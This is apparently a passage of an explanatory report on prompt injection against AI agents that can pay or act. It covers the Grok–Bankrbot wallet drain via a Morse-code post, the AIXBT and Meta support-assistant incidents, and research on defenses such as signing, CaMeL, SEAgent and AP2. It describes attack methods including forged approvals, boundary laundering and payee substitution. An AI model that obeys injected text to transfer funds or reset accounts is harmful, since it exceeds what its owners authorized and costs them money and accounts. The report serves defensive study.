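Grok acquired its wallet in March 2025, as described in The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). A user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new cryptocurrency token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot treated the suggestion as an order and issued the token. Other users then got Grok to launch 16 more. Trading in these tokens earned Grok's wallet over half a million dollars in fees.

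Bankr's anonymous founder, known as Deployer, then stopped Bankrbot from responding to Grok. Deployer told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". So Bankr knew almost 14 months before the loss that Grok's replies could trigger transactions from the wallet.

### The transfer of May 4, 2026

By May 2026, Bankrbot was responding to Grok again. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account of what followed. An attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker.

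The transfer is beyond doubt, because it is recorded on a public blockchain and Bankrbot announced it. The evidence for the Morse code is weaker. It comes from other people's posts, because the original message had disappeared from X before CryptoSlate could examine it.

Bankrbot identified the sender correctly: the reply came from Grok's real account, and Bankr gives control of a wallet to whoever controls the X account. As in version A of the invoice example, an outsider caused the right sender to issue the order. Nobody had set Grok up as an orchestrator, but Bankrbot gave its replies the authority of a customer's instructions, so the case resembles an order from a superior more than a message between equals.

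In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr said that a prompt injection got Grok to issue a transfer instruction, while CryptoSlate puts more weight on the handoff, because decoding a puzzle is ordinary work for a model until another system treats the answer as permission to spend. Bankr has a reason to emphasize Grok's part. A better-trained Grok might have refused, but translating Morse code is usually a harmless request, and Bankr could have prevented the loss whatever Grok wrote.

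### What the tokens were worth and how much came back

BeInCrypto valued the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives $155,000 to $180,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* relies on two press reports, one giving $200,000 and the other $150,000.

Because the theft involved 3 billion tokens, a price difference of less than two-thousandths of a cent per token accounts for the whole range of these figures. The figures are market values, not what the attacker received. The attacker sold the tokens quickly, and a large sale can push down the price of a small cryptocurrency. According to a Cryptopolitan article reposted by the exchange MEXC, DRB crashed after the theft and then recovered.

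The same article reported that Grok's wallet got all the funds back, converted into two other cryptocurrencies. Bankr's founder said only 80% was returned, which is more credible because the DRB Task Force, a group critical of Bankr, also said the attacker had offered to return 80%. The remaining 20% was worth about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation. Bankr said it would discuss that share with the DRB community, and CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

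The Task Force called the case outright theft and said the attacker made the offer only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, most of the money came back because the attacker was easy to identify, and a firm cannot count on that.

### A gift that unlocked transfers

Grok's wallet needed a Bankr Club Membership token to make such a transfer. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker sent the token to the wallet as a gift, which activated Bankrbot's full transfer features. The AI Incident Database also reports a gift, while CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found the token in the wallet beforehand.

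An outsider had already expanded what Grok's wallet could do once. In March 2025, an account needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a new token, and Grok's wallet did not have enough. The Block reports that someone from the Bankrbot community sent the tokens it lacked.

If the attacker sent the membership token, the same person supplied both the order and the power to carry it out. In the invoice example, this would be like a supplier mailing the firm a membership card that raises the payment agent's limit from $10,000 to $50,000.

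### The missing block and the missing reviewer

Deployer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot contained a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, and that Bankr left the rule out when it rewrote the agent. The 2025 article in The Block confirms that Bankr had stopped responding to Grok, but Bankr is the only source for why the rule disappeared. Deployer's stated reason for the rule has changed somewhat, from Grok's inability to look after money in 2025 to the danger of one language model passing an injection to another in 2026.

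The lost rule rejected messages from one sender without asking anyone for approval, so it was not a review gate. None of the accounts describes a point at which a person had to approve the transfer. The third of the three review-gate conditions therefore applies, because there was no gate to bypass or switch off.

CryptoSlate names human confirmation, spending limits and a list of approved recipients among the controls that would have changed the outcome. But it isn't obvious who would have given the confirmation, since Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. If Bankrbot had asked for confirmation in a reply on X, Grok might have answered.

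Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok. Account owners can also restrict the keys that other software uses to reach Bankrbot, or stop Bankrbot from acting on X replies. BeInCrypto describes these options as new, but CryptoSlate says owners already had them. The settings are optional, so they protect only wallets that someone actively manages. Because the block applies to Grok, it is unclear what would happen if an attacker used another chatbot that has a Bankr wallet.

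An attacker accessed 14 wallets in another security incident at Bankr that month, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Bankr halted transactions and promised to repay the affected users. It was still investigating at the time, so its announcement is not evidence of a second prompt injection.

### The AIXBT loss of March 2025

In an earlier, superficially similar loss on March 18, 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent away about 55 ETH, then worth roughly $100,000. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer said the breach affected its dashboard and a wallet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* adds that the attacker allegedly got into the secure dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts.

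According to that account, the attacker broke into the channel that AIXBT's operators used to give it orders. The attacker's text arrived where real instructions belonged, so the agent did not have to mistake outside text for an instruction. This is closer to stealing a manager's password than to hiding text in an invoice. An approval record like the one in version B would help only if the intruder couldn't create it from the same dashboard.

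*AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, nevertheless attributes the loss to manipulation through external inputs and rules out a system breach. This conflicts with the maintainer's account, which points to a different kind of failure. If PointGuard AI is right, AIXBT is a second case like Grok's.

### Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to email addresses they controlled, then using those addresses to reset the passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that they briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

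The attackers made their requests directly to the assistant, which could start a password reset itself, so no other agent was involved. They didn't need to override its instructions because it was meant to help people who had lost access to their accounts.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the assistant "functioned as intended". Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to verify that the email address belonged to the account. This explanation is plausible because comparing two email addresses is a job for ordinary software, though it also shifts blame away from the AI. Meta said it would fix the check before relaunching the tool.

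Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* calls the case a confused deputy problem. It argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts, but that a human support worker would have noticed something wrong and refused. The second claim is less certain, because attackers also trick human support staff into giving them access, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, pointed out.

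Bankrbot identified the account that sent the order but did not establish whether anyone entitled to the money wanted it sent. Meta's system did not establish that the person asking owned the account. Neither system required a person to approve the action. Meta had an automated check, but it didn't work.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, did protect accounts, because the assistant could reset a password but could not supply the second proof. Meta wrote that an attacker could log in after a reset only if the owner had not turned on this protection, and the attackers said their method failed against accounts that had it.

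Meta told the Office of the Maine Attorney General that a breach had affected 20,225 people. The breach began on April 17, and Meta discovered it on May 31. Stack Overflow treats the total as the number of accounts attackers took over. But in its letter, Meta describes its Nebraska count of 37 as an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the true total is somewhat below 20,225.

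### Payment requests planted on web pages

Security companies also search the web for hostile text aimed at AI agents. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks described 12 examples from live websites. Four were written to make an agent buy a subscription, donate money, order running shoes, or send $5,000 through PayPal.

The 12 examples make such requests seem more common than they are. Of all the company's detections, 6.2% were attempts to get unauthorized transactions, while 28.6% were attempts only to make a model produce irrelevant output. The company does not give the total number of detections, so the number of pages in the 6.2% is unknown.

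In April, Forcepoint, another security company, published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two of its ten examples were meant to obtain money. One was a $5,000 PayPal request on a site that Palo Alto Networks had already listed, so the two reports together contain at most five separate examples of this kind.

Sewani writes that every case follows the same sequence, which ends with an agent taking a real-world action, but the article gives no instance of an agent paying anyone. Palo Alto Networks says more explicitly that it had little evidence of which techniques succeeded, so it rated the severity of its examples by what the text was meant to achieve. Neither company reports any money lost to the text it found.

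Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections and published its results the same month. The archive collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google found few advanced attacks. Its researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, concluded that attackers had not yet used published attack research at scale.

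Google's finding sounds more reassuring than the two security companies' statements that attackers are "weaponizing" the technique. The findings are compatible, because the web can contain a few crude attempts but little sophisticated hostile text. Google has less to gain from alarming its readers than a company selling protection does. But Google did not search social media, and the message that emptied Grok's wallet was a post on X.

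Searches of this kind can overcount or undercount prompt injections. Google's early searches returned many false positives, such as research papers and articles that quote prompt injections to explain them. Forcepoint's searches for stock phrases had the same problem. Such searches would also miss an instruction in Morse code or a forged approval.

### Text found, actions taken and money lost

Hostile text on a web page becomes an attempted theft only when an agent reads it, and the attempt can succeed only if that agent, or another agent it directs, can make payments. These are separate stages, and the reports measure different ones.

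| Case or report | What the attacker supplied | What an agent is known to have done | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot | A public post | Sent 3 billion DRB tokens | $150,000 to $200,000, before returns |
| AIXBT | Two prompts, allegedly through its dashboard | Sent about 55 ETH | About $100,000 |
| Meta | Requests to a support assistant | Started password resets, affecting up to 20,225 people | None reported |
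| Palo Alto Networks | Four published examples seeking payments | No payment reported | None reported |
| Forcepoint | Two published examples seeking money | No payment reported | None reported |

The absence of reported losses in the last two rows is weak evidence that the text is harmless, because the companies looked at web pages, not at the accounts of people whose agents visited them. If an agent had sent $5,000 after reading one of those pages, the payment would have appeared in its owner's PayPal history, but the companies might not have known about it.

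### Why incidents do not give a success rate

Nobody has published the number of attempts behind any of these losses, so the news coverage doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. If the Grok loss was the only success among similar attempts on Bankrbot, the success rate was 5% if there were 20 attempts and 0.005% if there were 20,000.

Failed attempts rarely become public. An attacker has no reason to announce them, and a firm whose agent ignores a hostile invoice may never notice that it received one. Even Meta's official figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they omit requests that the assistant refused and resets that two-factor authentication made useless.

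Incident databases also have a classification problem. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) is an AI-generated entry in a monitor the OECD runs. It describes Grok as exploiting a loophole to create a wallet, although Bankr's software creates wallets automatically. The entry classifies the episode as a hazard, meaning that harm was possible but had not occurred. Of the three news articles listed there, the monitor labels two as hazards and one as background information. The OECD's later entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, counts the May 2026 loss as an incident. That is reasonable, but a chart of incidents would then show nothing in 2025 for the same weakness in the same two systems.

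Some losses are also much easier to see than others. In the Grok case, the order was a public post and anyone could inspect the payment on the blockchain. Meta's case could be counted partly because the company sent breach notices to state authorities. If a firm's payment agent pays a fraudulent supplier, the evidence is in private bank records and internal logs, and the firm may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud without learning that hostile text had redirected the agent.

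Reported losses alone don't show whether agent losses are more common on public blockchains or inside companies, because no published figures show what share of company losses becomes known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine cryptocurrency losses and one company loss are reported, and that 90% of losses on public blockchains become known. There would then be about ten cryptocurrency losses in total. There would be about 100 company losses if 1% of them became known, but only two if half did.

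## Tests of technical safeguards between agents

Controlled tests can count failed attacks, which reports of losses leave out. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested a system of six agents and reported that four safeguards together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Message signing produced the largest single reduction, which is also the hardest to explain because a manipulated agent can sign its own false message.

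### Fourteen attacks on six agents

The test system analyzed financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work, and five other agents retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analyzed data, checked results against regulations and wrote the output. The paper describes no agent that could make a payment. An attack succeeded if it got an agent to act outside its permitted role.

The attacker could plant text in material that an agent read, but did not control any agent. Paul and Nandy prepared 50 hostile texts for each of 14 types of attack. When a text failed in early rounds, they revised it to get past the agents' written instructions, which were the only protection in the baseline test.

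| Route | Success rate for each type of attack | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the user's input | Overriding instructions 22%, impersonating a privileged role 18%, changing the task 16% | 19% |
| Indirect, through tools | Poisoned documents 48%, poisoned responses from outside services 44%, poisoned tool descriptions 42%, altered data formats 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned replies 36%, imitation system messages 34%, flooding the receiver's context 28%, requests outside the intended chain 26% | 31% |
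| Cascading, through the orchestrator | Misrouting tasks 32%, corrupting combined results 28%, preventing a task from ending 24% | 28% |

Misrouting is the closest to version A of the invoice example, where hostile text causes the orchestrator to skip the finance director. In the paper's example, the orchestrator sends sensitive work to the calculation agent, which has no compliance checks.

### Four safeguards, alone and together

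Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to every message, along with a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it was written for, and the agents that contributed earlier. The receiving agent quarantines unsigned messages.

Boundary filtering inspects everything that enters or leaves an agent. Software checks the format and length of each message, and a small classifier predicts whether the message contains instructions or only data.

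Privilege scoping gives each agent credentials only for the tools its role requires. A gateway outside the model blocks all other calls, so the agent that retrieves documents cannot run code even if a prompt injection has fully compromised it.

Anomaly detection compares traffic between agents with a map of which agents normally contact which others. A separate monitoring agent, which can read messages but not change them, flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and out-of-order steps.

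| Safeguard | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filtering | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Privilege scoping | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy also report that privilege scoping stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Scoping would not help in version A, because making payments is the payment agent's role. Anomaly detection might help more, since an instruction to pay $40,000 with no earlier message to the director is a step out of order. But Chu points out that it needs a record of normal behavior across many sessions, which current agent software doesn't keep.

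The safeguards added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. The filter's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 29% of legitimate workflows with 15 messages would trigger at least one false alarm. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed.

### Problems with the figures

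The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each type of attack, the paper gives only the highest rate of the three, so the baseline doesn't describe any one system. Taking the highest result also inflates the figures. If all three models had a true rate of 30%, the highest of three results from 50 attempts each would average about 35%.

The combined rate of 4.2% does not match the table. Weighting each category by its number of attack types reproduces the 31.2% baseline, but the same calculation gives 3.2% for the four safeguards together. The individual rates of 1.2% and 2.8% are also odd, because an average of four rates that each come from 50 attempts can only be a multiple of half a percentage point.

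The filter's results are also hard to reconcile with its design. It inspected every message between agents, and its length limit was meant to stop attackers from flooding an agent's context. Yet the success rate for attacks between agents, which include flooding, stayed at 31%.

These discrepancies are much smaller than the reported reductions, so they don't make it likely that the safeguards were useless. But the attacks were set in advance and did not adapt to the safeguards. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defenses.

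### Why signing should not stop a manipulated agent

Signing stops a message that an outsider slips into the channel, because the outsider cannot forge a signature. Paul and Nandy give this as the reason signing works against injected instructions, but their attacker plants text in what an agent reads. That agent then writes the harmful message itself, as the orchestrator does in version A, and the system would sign it like any other message.

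The numbers are another reason for the same doubt. The paper credits signing with preventing three of the four types of attack between agents, all except flooding, which succeeded in 28% of attempts. If signing had blocked those three completely and left flooding unchanged, the average success rate across the four types would have been 7%, not 2.8%. The researchers may have inserted some test messages without signatures, or the receiving agents may have used the record of contributors to distrust outside text, but the paper describes neither.

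Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the two situations separately in *Signed but Not Safe*. In their system, an orchestrator reads a request and lists its requirements, and software signs the list. Two worker agents propose settings, a final agent combines them, and fixed code checks the result against the list. The tasks were synthetic cases in IT access, finance approval and supplier onboarding. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements.

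| Model | List altered after it was written, unsigned | List altered after it was written, signed | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, hostile line added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Signing stopped every alteration in transit, as the mathematics guarantees, but it did so by halting the task, so the system completed none of the requests under that attack. When the hostile line reached the orchestrator before signing, every violation came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The models tested were small, and a stronger one might have ignored the line, but the signature would have been valid either way.

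Chen and colleagues then added checks before signing, such as whether the list covered every sentence in the request that stated an obligation. The checks blocked all the injected violations. They also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. The system would have failed many of those requests anyway, so the share of tasks completed correctly fell by only 8.3, 2.8 and 0 percentage points. These results are a best case for the checks, because the researchers drew some of the word lists from these attacks.

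### False approvals with valid signatures

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system closer to the invoice example. One agent researched a task, a second reviewed it, and a third acted on a database of emails. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged an approval every time.

With no further protection, the third agent carried out every unsafe action. When software also checked each action against a separate policy, the agent carried out none, although the reviewer was still compromised in every trial. The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the protections one at a time. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, but signed approvals alone gave no protection. They ran this comparison only once, on 60 tasks, but the result follows from the design,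 since an attacker with the key can sign anything.

The policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the test, an advantage a firm would not have. A separately written list of permitted actions worked equally well, but the same group wrote it, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that software can enforce a correct policy when the reviewing agent fails, but not how hard it is to write one. That difficulty matters more for payments, where a fraudulent invoice and a real one may call for the same action.

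In another test, the researchers left the reviewing model in place and hid a forged approval in a document. The model approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery also led it to block 49.1% of the legitimate ones. Adding a filter that removed claims of prior approval reduced this to 7.4%. The reviewer then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy blocked those. The forged approvals were easy to spot, and a subtler one might have gotten past both the filter and the reviewer. In version A, such a filter might also remove the orchestrator's truthful statements that the director had approved a payment.

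In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated what a model requests from what a tool carries out. They gave models claims of approval with invalid proofs, such as a wrong signer or an expired date. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool rejected every invalid proof, so none of the requested actions took place.

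The tool could not detect a false claim if its proof was valid. In a test that used only Llama 4 Maverick, every false claim went through once the attacker had compromised enough signers to satisfy the policy. Requiring two signers instead of one forces an attacker to compromise both. But the added protection depends on the signers being independent, and two agents that read the same hostile invoice might both sign the same false approval.

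*PCM* (2026) proposes that agents support the claims in their messages with a different kind of evidence, log entries recorded by a party other than the sender. An agent asking another to refund $120 on an order would include such entries in its request. The director's approval record in version B is evidence of this kind.

### CaMeL and the boundary between agents

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is designed to limit the effects of hostile text even when that text manipulates the model reading it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program setting out the steps. A second model reads the outside content but has no tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply rules to each tool call. Hostile text can affect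 the data the program handles but cannot add a step.

This protection can fail when one CaMeL agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three such agents to summarize job applications from a database and send the summary to a coworker. The database contained a hostile instruction. The instruction did not change the orchestrator's program, but the program pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and planned from it, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The paper calls this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent had marked as untrusted reached the next as a trusted instruction.

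The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The first is an instruction, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The second carries any such material, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees it. Software enforces the separation, so it doesn't depend on the orchestrator's judgement.

The researchers tested the design on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator directs two to four subordinates. They ran 949 attacks for each model and each level of protection.

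| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

When CaMeL protected each agent separately, every attack that succeeded exploited the boundary between agents. Such attacks were rare, so most of the benefit came from protecting the agents individually.

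The loss in completed tasks was much larger. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models, the total loss was about 14 points. Most failures occurred because a program written in advance could not respond to what the agents discovered during the task.

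For those two models, a firm would give up about one task in seven to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. That may still be worthwhile for payments, since one bad transfer can cost more than many unfinished tasks. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, and the paper warns that GPT-5.5's 0% without CaMeL may reflect the benchmark more than the model.

CaMeL would prevent some versions of the invoice attack. If the orchestrator's program always sends invoices above $10,000 to the director, hostile text cannot remove that step. But outside data can still determine which planned steps the program follows. If the program skips the director when an invoice is already approved, and a model checks for approval by reading the invoice, a forged approval note would be enough to bypass the director.

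Hostile text can also change the details of a permitted action. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated this on CaMeL with a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give front-door access to a relative, using an ID from a recent message. Hostile text in the message substituted the attacker's ID, and the agent gave the attacker access without any change to its planned steps. A payment agent that takes the supplier's account number from an invoice is vulnerable to the same substitution. CaMeL can apply rules about where such details may come from, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any.

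### SEAgent and the path to a payment

Ji and colleagues' own design, SEAgent, lets agents plan as they go and checks the path information takes to a tool. Each tool, agent and database has labels that show, for example, whether its content comes from a trusted source and how much harm it could do. As the agents work, software draws a graph of the connections between them. Before a tool runs, the software checks the graph against a set of rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

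One rule blocks any sensitive action, such as a payment, that follows from unverified outside content, no matter how many agents are involved in between. The rule applies even when a manipulated orchestrator sends a subordinate an instruction with no sign of the attack, because the graph still connects the payment to the hostile text.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks against an unprotected agent succeeded 39.14% of the time overall and 51.39% of the time in the banking tasks. With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or a second benchmark, InjecAgent. Both benchmarks test single agents. For attacks through a second agent, Ji and colleagues give only a worked example, in which an untrusted web-browsing agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door and SEAgent blocks the request.

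The safeguards differed in how much they reduced task completion. The table shows the share of correct tool calls on API-Bank, a set of single-agent tasks. The researchers tested SEAgent without its memory component, then tested it with that component on a different form of the tasks.

| Tools needed | Unprotected | SEAgent without memory | Unprotected, second form | SEAgent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
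| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

Ji and colleagues describe the overall drop with memory, from 72.97% to 68.29%, as modest, but the drop on two-tool tasks is large. SEAgent completed 74.24% of travel goals in multi-agent tasks, compared with 71.97% for an unprotected system. That result is weak evidence of how much protection reduces performance, because the researchers had switched off the labels and rules.

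The rule that makes SEAgent effective would also be a serious obstacle for a firm that pays invoices. Every invoice is unverified outside content and every payment is a sensitive action based on one, so SEAgent would block all the legitimate payments along with the fraudulent one. The firm could label its invoices as trusted, but that would let the attack through. It could instead set the rule to ask a person to approve each payment, which would turn the safeguard into a review gate. SEAgent raised only two false alarms in the single-agent tests, both after an agent had consulted Wikipedia, but few ordinary tasks require sensitive actions based on unverified content as often as accounts payable does.

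### Attackers who adapt

A filter classifies text by its meaning, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes. Rewording doesn't help against a fixed rule like the one in version B, as long as the attacker can't alter the facts the rule depends on.

*AutoDojo* (2026) measures how much filters lose when attacks adapt to them. With GPT-4o-mini, success rates changed as follows.

| Filter | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
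|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| DataFilter | 21.4% | 36.6% |

Adapting the attacks had relatively little effect against Progent, which applies programmed rules to an agent's tool calls. But with Progent, the model completed fewer than 7% of legitimate tasks on this benchmark, compared with 46.7% without a defense, so the attacks may have failed partly because the agent did so little. Progent had preserved performance on AgentDojo, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on how well the rules fit the work. Filters could reduce performance just as much. With ProtectAI, the model completed 1.7% of tasks.

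*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defense. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so 41.8% is not a rate for ordinary tasks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 50% of the time against eight defenses and more than 90% of the time against twelve.

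Fixed checks have done better in the few direct comparisons. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defenses against more than 20,000 attacks from a system that learned from its failures. The attacks tried to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary software that checked the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Software can find a secret by searching for the exact text, but that kind of search can't distinguish a fraudulent invoice from a real one.

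Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same decisions, using Qwen3-8B. Fixed code caught 78.7% of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model given the same information caught 59.0%. The code missed the rest because the list it checked against was wrong. The other two models produced too few bad decisions for a useful comparison.

These results don't establish how well CaMeL or Progent would withstand a determined attacker who knows the rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) called this an open question in June and proposed a test. The attacker would try to falsify the labels that show where data came from, find gaps in the policy, and persuade the person who approves exceptions to grant one. Any of these attacks could defeat a payment rule that holds against every rewording of an invoice.

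## Human approval and payment authorisation

A payment rule that no rewording of an invoice can get around can still fail if the reviewer approves exceptions carelessly, or if the approval releases a different payment. Software can't make the reviewer careful, but it can do a lot to tie each approval to the right payment.

### What makes an approval binding

In version B of the invoice example, the payment service won't pay more than $10,000 without an approval record from the director. How much protection this gives depends on what the director sees, how the request arrives, what the approval covers and where the check takes place.

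The person approving a payment needs to see the real payee and amount. If the orchestrator writes the approval request, injected text that redirects the payment can also shape its description, and the approver may think a routine bill is going to a regular supplier. The payment service can avoid this by building the approval screen from the details of the payment it is about to make. The screen should also show whether the account number matches the one the firm has on file for that supplier, because a fraudulent invoice can pair a familiar name with a different account.

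The approval request has to arrive out of band, meaning through a separate channel that the agents can't write to or alter. Unit 42 recommended this after demonstrating an unrequested share purchase. A question in the orchestrator's chat window doesn't qualify, because the orchestrator both writes the question and passes on the answer. A prompt in the bank's app on the director's phone would qualify, as long as the agents can't operate the phone. A code sent to the director's email might not qualify if the orchestrator reads that inbox to collect invoices.

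Each approval should cover one transaction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the agent executes. To prevent this, the payment service can compare the payment with the approval record immediately before paying. It can then mark the record as used, so that a genuine approval for a $40,000 invoice doesn't release $40,000 twice.

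The payment service also has to make this check for every way of sending money. If the payment agent holds a credential for a second service that doesn't require an approval record, it can pay without the director's review. Privilege scoping can remove that credential. ServiceNow's supervised mode has the same limit because it protects only the tools for which a customer has turned it on.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

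Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar ideas to AI agents that shop for people. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records, called mandates, in place of an agent's claim that the user agreed. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items. The Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for that purchase.

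When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs a description of the purchase and sends it to the shopping agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the user and obtains a signature.
3. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, checks the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a credential for this payment.
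4. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the description it signed, then starts the payment.
5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase.

Both mandates are tied to the merchant's description by a hash, a short code calculated from that description, so a mandate for one purchase won't match another. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts that record whether they accepted the mandates.

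AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and all verification must run in deterministic code. As in version B, a prompt injection could make the agent propose a bad purchase but could not supply the user's signature.

The separation between roles may be weaker in practice because one company can play several or all of them. A verifier can also confirm a signature using a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. The verifier then relies on the provider to have obtained the user's consent.

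### When the user is absent

A user who won't be present for a purchase can sign "open" mandates in advance. These limit what the agent may buy instead of approving a finalized purchase. The limits can include allowed merchants and acceptable items, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which describes an earlier version, gives the example of a customer authorizing an agent to buy a particular pair of sneakers from a particular shop on the day of release if they cost less than €250.

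The agent later finds a purchase and signs for it with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check the agent's signature, the user's earlier signature, and whether the purchase meets every limit relevant to them. Each open mandate names the agent's key so that a different agent can't use it. The specification recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

The specification also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't use one mandate for several purchases. But the shopping agent itself has to follow this rule, and AP2 otherwise treats that agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might ignore the rule, so the companies checking the mandates would have to look for reuse themselves.

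Nobody reviews the individual purchase in this mode. Hostile text can still steer the agent toward a bad purchase within the limits, such as sneakers at €249 when the shop also sells them for €180, so the limits only cap the loss. In the invoice example, the equivalent would be a director approving in advance all invoices from listed suppliers up to a fixed sum.

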